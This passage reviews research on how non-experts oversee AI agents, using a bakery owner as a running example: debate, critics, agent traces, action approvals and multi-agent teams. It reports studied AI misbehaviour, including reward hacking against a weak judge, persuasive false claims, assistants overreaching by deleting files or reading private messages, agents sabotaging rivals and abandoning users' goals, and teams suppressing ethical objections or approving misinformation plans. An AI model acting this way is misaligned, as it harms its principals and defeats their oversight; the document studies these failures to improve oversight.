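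A lay principal can easily meet the first condition, since almost any competent critic knows more tax law than she does. The second is harder to meet. If the critic objects that the tax agent used the wrong purchase date for the oven, she can check the date on the invoice. But if it objects that the agent applied the wrong depreciation schedule, she can only choose which of the two to trust.

The critic's opening statement produced all the gain, and further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts. For routine work, the baker could therefore have one agent write the answer and another write a single short objection, which would take her much less time to read than a full debate. The finding applies to AI judges on problems with checkable answers. In some disputes, the decisive fact could still come out only in a later reply, as the expedited passport did in the debate about Bali.

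Critics also help during training, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6, and stayed there. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent. The baker doesn't train her agents, but she might benefit if their suppliers trained them with a critic.

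### Agents that try to agree

Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement resolution, their procedure in which two agents look for the crux of a dispute together instead of competing. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two AI models had disagreed, with exactly one of them right. The judges were much weaker models.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
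| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two agents | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets. Its lead depended heavily on the agents, averaging 21.3 points with one pair and 4.3 with the other. Debate did slightly worse than choosing between the two answers at random.

However, the more accurate agent in each pair was right on an average of 64.6 percent of these questions. A judge who always followed that agent and ignored the discussion would have done better than one who used disagreement resolution. This suggests that the baker could oversee her agents with less work. She could have the accountant grade a sample of each agent's past work to learn which is usually right, then give that agent's answer more weight when they disagree.

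The judges contributed very little. The agents ended in agreement at least 96 percent of the time, and in one check the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers the agents had agreed on. The agents were also usually confident when they held or adopted a wrong answer, so their confidence would not have helped her spot the errors.

The benefit depended on how weak the judge was. With one pair of agents, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. On this evidence, the baker might let two tax agents work out a legal disagreement together, because she is a weak judge of tax law, but have them debate facts about her kitchen that she can check. However, no people acted as judges in these tests, and Carro and colleagues found that people and weaker AI models can react quite differently to the same debate.

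### Will the more persuasive side win?

All of these procedures would fail if people believed whichever system argued most skilfully, regardless of the facts. AI systems are skilled persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In experiments with nearly 7,000 listeners, each persuader tried to change a stranger's view of a British policy question in a text conversation. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them.

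The advantage came mostly from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than coached debaters. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

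This is strong evidence against relying on a single persuasive agent, and it fits the poor results for consultancy. It is weaker evidence against debate, because nobody was arguing the other side and most policy questions have no known correct answer. In a debate between two copies of the same model, the two sides are about equally skilled, so the outcome is more likely to depend on the facts. That may be why people corrected many more errors than they introduced after the debates about science.

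Even when debaters are equally skilled, one may use tactics that exploit the judge's biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common bias. They made the speeches longer, filled them with jargon, added logical fallacies, or put a favourable claim first to frame the rest. Across 369 human judges, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI model, so an average attempt might have less effect. Still, a shift of 8.6 points towards the wrong side would leave a judge who is normally right 58 percent of the time no better than guessing.

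Length is the easiest tactic to control. When Kenton and colleagues trained their critic without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the AI judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they also prevented some useful explanation. The baker can give both sides the same word limit, ask for plain words, and have them state their three most important facts, with a source for each.

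Using the same model on both sides creates a different risk. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models argue more convincingly for positions they already hold, although its judge was an AI model rather than a person. If both copies misread a tax rule in the same way, the copy assigned to the correct reading has to argue against its own belief and may do it badly. The debate would then favour the shared mistake. Using two different models might avoid this, but one could be more persuasive than the other.

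### One question at a time

In these experiments, the researchers gave the judge the question to decide. The baker instead receives a tax return with a hundred entries, and a debate won't help with a wrong entry unless somebody disputes it. The judges also knew that one of two answers was right. The baker's lease agents might both be wrong, for example if they argue over whether she or the landlord must pay for the duct when the lease splits the cost.

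The experiments also took less of each judge's time than the baker's work would take of hers. The sessions run by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes each, and the average participant judged around nine debates. If the baker's five agents produced 20 disputed points a day, judging them at that pace would take her 3 hours and 40 minutes, on top of running the shop. She might begin to skim, or favour the agent that had been right last week.

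Her verdicts would also affect one another. If she decides that the landlord must pay for the duct, the tax agent has to remove its cost from her deductions, and the insurance agent may need to change who insures it. One wrong verdict could produce three wrong documents that are consistent with each other. None of these experiments had a person judge ongoing work from several agents, so they can't show how accurate she would be after a week of it.

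## Experiments in which people check an agent's work

In a debate, two agents have already found the disputed point. More often, one agent returns a finished answer and a trace, the record of its steps, reasons and sources, and the person in charge has to work out whether anything is wrong. Most experiments on this use everyday tasks that need little specialist knowledge, so their results are probably the best the baker could expect when checking specialist work.

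### Three errands at once

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and lets its user watch, edit its plan or take over. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used AI agents before.

In the first study, each person ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Together, the person and agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical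 faults.

The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

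These people knew enough to check the agent's work, since anyone can look up a ticket price, but they were short of time and couldn't easily see what the agent had done. The baker could make the same mistakes with an insurance quote. With a tax return, she would also face errors that she couldn't recognise even if she looked at them.

### Three ways to show the work

Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

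- The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the screenshots behind them.
- The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, ticked off the requirements that the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions it had made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these displays to judge whether finished answers were right. They could also open the full trace.

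| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best and took longest. But each display came with its own set of questions, which may explain some of the difference. Each percentage in the table is also based on at most about two dozen judgments.

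The study is more convincing on why people missed errors. Six of the twelve justified a wrong verdict by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A sensible plan can still go wrong at one step, and a flowchart shows the plan but not how the agent carried out each step. If the baker reads that her insurance agent collected three quotes, compared the cover and chose the cheapest, she will probably approve, because she would have done the same. She can't see from that account that the agent entered the wrong kind of oven.

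Hiding the process didn't work well either. Some people felt lost when they saw only the checklist, and they went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers built one interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

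Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People took an average of 271 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the original interface and 230 seconds with the new one. Dividing the 41-second difference by a standard deviation of about 62 gives 0.67, and a correction for small samples lowers this to 0.65. The paper reports it as −0.65 because the time went down.

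| Outcome | Original | New | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (out of 7) after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the study was small. The time saving could be very large or zero, and it was measured only on the errors that people found. Over all answers, the new interface saved an average of 12 seconds. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

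The gain in accuracy amounts to only two more correct verdicts out of 48, and the published averages imply that both came from right answers that people had wrongly rejected with the original interface. With either interface, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers. That result is a measurement of the kind of catch rate that the baker had to guess when she ranked her checks. The people were technology workers who understood the questions and spent about four minutes on each answer.

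Green ticks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent reported meeting it, whether or not it had. People also tended to check the parts where they could be certain, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere. The baker might add up every column of her tax return, find the totals correct, and feel more confident about a deduction she isn't entitled to.

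Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the interfaces, since people who have their own answer can check the agent's equally well with either one. The baker could check a search for ticket prices this way, but not a tax return, because she can't prepare one herself.

Other displays also save time. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people were 38 percent faster at answering questions about what an agent had done when they used a better display, though finding a fact in a record is easier than noticing that something is wrong. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gave 14 people web pages that they could operate as well as read. If the agent had searched in the wrong town, the user could change the town on the page and see the correct results. This reduced both time and perceived effort. An insurance quote could work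 the same way, with a form where the baker can change the number of employees and see the new price.

### Explanations for people who can't check

Office workers checking ticket prices are a poor stand-in for someone who reads tax advice without knowing tax. The high-school graduates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) were a closer match. They saw AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. They knew the vocabulary, but most couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

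| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were given arguments for and against. But each figure rests on only about 100 judgments, so the gap between 54 and 47 percent could easily be chance.

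Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures are more favourable to the traces than this conclusion suggests, since the full reasoning helped people recognise right answers and didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. People who said they couldn't solve a problem at all judged answers correctly slightly more often with the full reasoning (58.9 percent) than with arguments for and against (56.7 percent). But the baker should worry about feeling helped, because when people rated the reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and only 56 percent of their judgments were correct.

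*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research that suggests why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance, the acceptance of AI output that is wrong. They help only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. A page of tax reasoning does neither for the baker, but a link to the invoice line that gives the date of purchase makes checking almost effortless.

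### Whether adding a person helps

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better in that experiment (g = −0.23). People often wrongly cite this meta-analysis as proof that people and AI do worse together than apart. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, describe the combined teams as worse on average "than either alone".

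Combining people with an AI system beat either alone when the people were better to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI system was right 73 percent of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the combination scored 69. On the birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the combination scored 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject also know when to trust themselves over the system.

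This fits the escalation rule, under which the baker's opinion on a tax question may do more harm than good. She should overrule the web-shop agent about hazelnuts and leave the tax agent's return for the accountant to correct. But in most of these experiments, a person chose between a few options after seeing a recommendation, and the AI systems were mostly older kinds.

An October 2026 update covers generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers and extracted data, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. The update draws on 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work.

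Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations could produce these gains without helping people catch errors. If an AI system is usually right, people become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument raised the share of right answers that people accepted from 60 to 74 percent, and the share of wrong answers they accepted from 54 to 58 percent. If the system were right 95 percent of the time, the same change would raise the share of correct judgments from about 60 to 72 percent, even though people would catch fewer errors.

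### Checking the plan before the work starts

Many agents show a plan before they act, which in principle lets a user stop a mistake early. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could step in while it worked, and others could do both or neither.

Being involved didn't make people's trust more accurate. For the three tasks with faulty plans, at most 27 percent of people in any group judged the plan correctly. People who could edit the plans improved one clumsy plan but damaged plans that had been perfect. On one task with a perfect plan, the success rate was 95 percent when people left everything to the agent and 75 percent when they could edit the plan but not step in later.

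Users who stepped in while the agent worked clearly improved results on one task, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from about 5 percent to a little over 20 percent. The user could compare a concrete choice with what she had asked for, which is easier than judging whether an abstract plan will work. Most people still missed the mismatch. The baker should probably spend less time checking her insurance agent's plan and more time checking the application form it has filled in.

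Another approach is to make users answer a question before they can approve anything. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to say what would happen if a step changed. A third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

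People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. The difference was significant compared with people who answered "what if" questions, but not compared with people who were given no questions. A second analysis, which allowed for differences between individuals, linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback. It's still plausible that looking for assumptions helps, but this experiment doesn't settle whether it does. Participants preferred the "what if" questions, which worked worst, so the baker shouldn't choose a review method by how thorough it feels.

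### Approving actions one at a time

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry and were much more like the non-expert overseer. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them.

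People who had to approve or reject each of the assistant's actions approved 40 percent of the unnecessary ones. Some of these were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third of the group let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages. Participants spent roughly eight seconds on each request. They reviewed only 18 requests, so fatigue is unlikely to explain these approvals; an action that sounds useful is easy to approve, even if nobody asked for it.

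Another group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unnecessary actions, though the size of the gap is uncertain because Yan later added some participants to the group without random assignment. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions referred to them. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the baker may be serving a customer. If she is sure an agent should never cancel a policy, she should set that rule to "never".

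Approval fatigue would presumably make all this worse, but Yan didn't measure it, and the evidence for it comes mostly from companies and users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information for anyone to judge it. For example, a user might approve a command with a routine name without knowing what the script behind it would do. Fewer requests would help with fatigue, but they wouldn't help users judge a request that lacks the necessary information.

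### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, an agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's safety, accuracy and next steps from more material than she can read. They say she relies on quick impressions, such as whether a summary sounds fluent, and also gradually loses skill in the way Bainbridge described.

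Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the problem, though they haven't observed this. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, simplified summaries. The next version of the agent would then be even harder to check. The worry is reasonable, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval by software workers may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

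Their position paper reports no new experiment. Much of the research behind it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, which differs from supervising an agent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the best-known field evidence of skill loss, a study of experienced doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine, they found growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. But the study included only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly.

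The baker has no knowledge of tax law to lose, but she could become less familiar with her own business, and that familiarity is her most reliable check on the agents' work. If agents write the ingredient lists and order the flour for two years, she may forget which supplier's chocolate contains traces of nuts.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies, with very different amounts of evidence behind them:

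| Remedy | Evidence | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the agent's answer | Experiments with single AI suggestions, not long agent tasks | She writes down the number of staff before opening the insurance form |
| Answer a question about what an approval assumes | The mixed results from the writing tasks | She names one fact the plan depends on |
| Plant known errors to test the reviewer | Airport security does this with images of fake weapons | A friend changes two allergen warnings in a test copy |
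| Review related actions together | Mostly argument | She reads all of a week's web-shop changes at once |
| Practise the task without AI | Mostly argument from research on skill loss | She writes one ingredient list a month herself |
| Notice when a reviewer stops asking for evidence | A new proposal | She counts how often she opens a source |

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues provided some of the evidence for the first remedy. People followed wrong AI suggestions less often when the design made them think first, for instance by asking them to decide before they saw the suggestion. But they liked the most effective designs least, which gives companies a reason not to offer those designs.

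Mitchell and colleagues accept that better displays and explanations are necessary, but argue that they won't solve the problem, because a tired person won't use them well. The Microsoft experiment gives this some support, since people who were alert didn't catch more errors with a carefully designed interface. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the comparison with search engines, which people learned to use well, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. How people's judgment changes over months of supervising agents is still an open question, because all the experiments described here on checking an agent's work were short.

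### What a trace for a lay reader should show

These results suggest a trace that begins with whatever the reader can confirm or correct, and keeps the agent's steps underneath for anyone who wants them. Suppose the baker asked for insurance under $3,000 a year, and the agent recommends a policy that costs $2,700. The top of the trace might look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The landlord has approved the change: **not yet**. The policy names the gas oven: yes, page 2 of the quote. It covers $500,000 of damage: yes, page 1. |
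| Assumptions | The bakery has six employees. Nobody uses the ovens at night. |
| Not found | Whether the policy covers a fire in the ventilation duct. The quote doesn't mention ducts. |
| What would change the answer | Baking at night would raise the price to $3,400, above your limit. |

She lights her ovens at three in the morning, so she would see at once that the second assumption is wrong. A description of the agent's steps would show the same mistake only as a box the agent filled in on a form.

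She should write the requirements herself before the agent starts. Otherwise, an agent that misunderstood the job would draw up the wrong list and then meet every item on it. Each "yes" should point to a passage in a document that the agent didn't write, since a "yes" based on the agent's own account can give false confidence. Unmet requirements should come first, as one of the Microsoft participants suggested, because people skim.

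Listing what the agent didn't find addresses a complaint from the same studies. One participant thought the other displays suggested unjustified confidence, and liked the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. In the aquarium task, a line saying "child's ticket price not found, estimated" might have alerted the three people who missed the problem.

The last row is the least tested. Ghosh and colleagues got poor results when they asked people to work out for themselves how a change would affect the outcome. Having the agent state the effect should be easier for the reader, though no experiment described here has tried it. Knowing the effect also helps the baker see which assumptions are worth checking. If a seventh employee would add only $20 to the premium, she doesn't need to look up the payroll.

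An agent can't list assumptions it hasn't identified, so a short list may be incomplete. Two of the Microsoft participants were suspicious of short lists for this reason. She also won't be able to judge some of the entries. If the tax agent lists the assumption that the oven "qualifies for full first-year expensing", she can't tell whether that is true. Beside an entry like that, the trace should name the person who can confirm it and show whether they have done so.

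## Experiments on teams of agents

A trace can list only the assumptions and doubts that reach whoever writes it. When the baker's five agents work through an orchestrator, agents that know less may talk the tax agent out of a correct answer, and one agent's objection may never reach the baker. Researchers tested for both problems in 2026, mostly by giving groups of agents a task and scoring the results.

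### When one agent knows best

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four AI models into a discussion without assigning them roles. Each model first answered alone. The four then talked for four rounds, and the majority view at the end became the team's answer.

Some of the tasks came from research on human teams. In one, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon, and NASA's ranking is the answer key. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it NASA's reasoning about every item. The teams' rankings had 79 percent more error than the expert's. Telling the teams who the expert was made no real difference, as their rankings still had 82 percent more error. Human teams in earlier studies matched their expert once they knew who it was.

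The transcripts suggest why. In one, the expert argued against moving a heating unit up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and spacesuits already control temperature. Another member called these points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. The more often members compromised like this, the further the team fell behind its expert, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The gap also widened as teams grew from two to eight members, which Pappu and colleagues call expertise dilution. They suspect that developers train models to be too agreeable, but they haven't tested this by comparing them with models that lack that training.

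In tax, a compromise could be worse than either side's answer. If the tax agent finds that the baker may deduct $10,000 and the other agents recommend a cautious $4,000, a $7,000 deduction may be wrong under every reading of the rule.

The ranking tasks used small, old models. Pappu and colleagues also tested stronger ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five standard test sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

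| Test set | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Teams did better in these experiments than the paper's summary implies. According to the summary, teams lose up to 41.1 percent "even when explicitly told who the expert is". But that figure comes from a team that did not know who the expert was. It scored 28 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with the 47.5 it would have scored by giving the right answer whenever any member had it. Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five sets.

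However, the researchers used the models' results to decide which model was the expert on each question, and the baker has no answer key. She can only say that the tax agent is the expert on tax questions, which is a much rougher guide. It would be safer for her to see the tax agent's sealed first answer next to the group's agreed answer.

She shouldn't order the other agents to defer completely to the specialist, though, because the specialist may be wrong. Compromise dilutes bad advice as well as good. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage its team, the team's results barely suffered.

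### Facts that only one agent has

Sometimes no single agent knows the answer because the facts are spread among them. Suppose the baker is choosing between two units for a second shop. All her agents know that the first is cheaper and on a busier street. Only the insurance agent knows that it has flooded twice, only the lease agent knows that the landlord can end the lease with a month's notice, and only the food-safety agent knows that it has no room for a second sink. If they discuss only what they all know, they will recommend the wrong unit.

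Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options of this kind, with 400 trials for each model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models picked it 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

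The baker can run a small version of this test herself, without knowing any law. In a trial copy of her files, she gives only the lease agent a letter that should change the decision, then asks the orchestrator for a recommendation. If the recommendation doesn't mention the letter, she knows that the team loses facts.

Agents can also be too quick to believe each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent accuracy however often the dishonest agent lied, while two weaker models fell to about 62 percent.

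Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting would help with the first problem but worsen the second. Requiring each agent to attach the document its claim comes from should help with both, because a colleague could then check an unusual fact instead of taking it on trust.

### A chief agent and other arrangements

How the agents were organized made little difference in an Anthropic experiment where groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were only told to form teams and cooperate, some had prescribed roles such as programming and play-testing, and some had a "CEO" whose assignments the others had to follow. All the games were bad, with confusing screens and a pace too fast for people, so the experiment can't show whether a CEO would help with a job the agents are able to do.

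The choice of model mattered more. Older models produced hundreds of conflicting contributions and then abandoned most of them. Most of the newer models avoided conflict by hardly touching each other's files. The baker's specialists might do the same, each keeping to its own documents. Nobody would then notice an inconsistency between the insurance form and the payroll unless something compared them.

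Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at the same time, 18 gave their separate branches of the code the same name. This is a small example of the correlated errors that make a second opinion from the same model less useful than it appears.

Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the other two. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or without a resolution.

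Even some of the truces would worry a principal, because in several runs the agents held a contest between their versions and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. The baker could cause a mild conflict of this kind by telling the web-shop agent to keep product pages short and the food-safety agent to add full allergen warnings to the same pages. She would want to settle it herself, since she knows that no law sets the length of her pages and that a customer could be allergic to nuts.

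### Objections that never leave the team

Some doubts are about whether a plan is lawful or fair, and the baker is responsible for that too. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Ten were consulting jobs based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies. The other two were software jobs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

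In one consulting job, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent recognised that the most profitable approach would be predatory and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. Shen and colleagues scored its proposal 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed marketing the loans to people in low-income areas, and its proposal scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Single agents refused such jobs more often than teams did, but about 78 percent of the ethics gap between them on the consulting jobs remained after the researchers excluded all refusals.

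Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns by email, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored the messages and then left the objectors out of later ones. Agents also did little to check each other's work. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a plan that would spread as much misinformation as possible. The colleague had written a more balanced program, but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Similarly, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop one misbehaving group.

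Shen and colleagues varied the consulting teams in 90 ways, with 3 to 16 agents and both flat and hierarchical structures, and found that structure had little effect. The choice of model had a large effect. With Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, though one of them scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the size of the gap in a current team is unknown.

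The way the objections disappeared is still a useful warning, because a baker who reads only the final proposal would mistake the lack of objections for agreement. She could have every agent write its objections to a file that the orchestrator can't edit, and have a program forward them to her unchanged, as with the stop conditions in a sound hand-off. She could judge many of them herself, because it takes no expertise to assess an objection such as "this charges the poorest customers most".

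### Remedies for a team that shares a budget

The baker's agents also have to share her $40,000 and her calendar. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a harder case, in which agents work for different people but share one resource. Across 77 scenarios, they compared teams, in which each user had a separate agent, with a single coordinator agent that worked for everyone. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

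The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message each other. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient moved to make room got a new one.

| What the agents shared | Team | Coordinator | What helped the team most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% | 64% | A leader told to rank jobs by value |
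| A queue of software fixes before a deadline | 81% | 92% | A stated order of priority |
| A clinic's calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |

In a fourth setting, a group ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Because the baker's agents all work for her alone, they have less reason to compete, and the gaps might be smaller for her. Some of the remedies would suit her better than others.

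A named leader improved results at every team size in the computing budget experiment, where much of the trouble was that no agent took charge. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. But in the group orders, allowing only a leader to place the order made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 47 percent succeeded with a leader and 46 percent with no change. The baker's orchestrator is already a leader, and these results suggest that it will help only if it has information about what matters most to her.

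Stated priorities fit her situation best because she can set them herself, without a group of users having to agree on whose wishes come first. With the queue of software fixes, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority recovered about 97 percent of the best value, with or without a leader, though this rests on a few runs of three scenarios. Her list might put fire cover first, the opening date second and the price third. With such a list, the helper in the earlier example would have known not to give up certainty about the gas oven to save $900.

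Making agents read their messages before acting would suit almost any team. In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it was in the agent's working context before the order only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Paliskara and colleagues added a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. The check fixed 73 percent of failed Opus 5 orders, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 percent. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 percent. The baker could use the same check, which requires no judgment from her or the agents, to stop the insurance agent from buying a policy while a message from the lease agent is unread.

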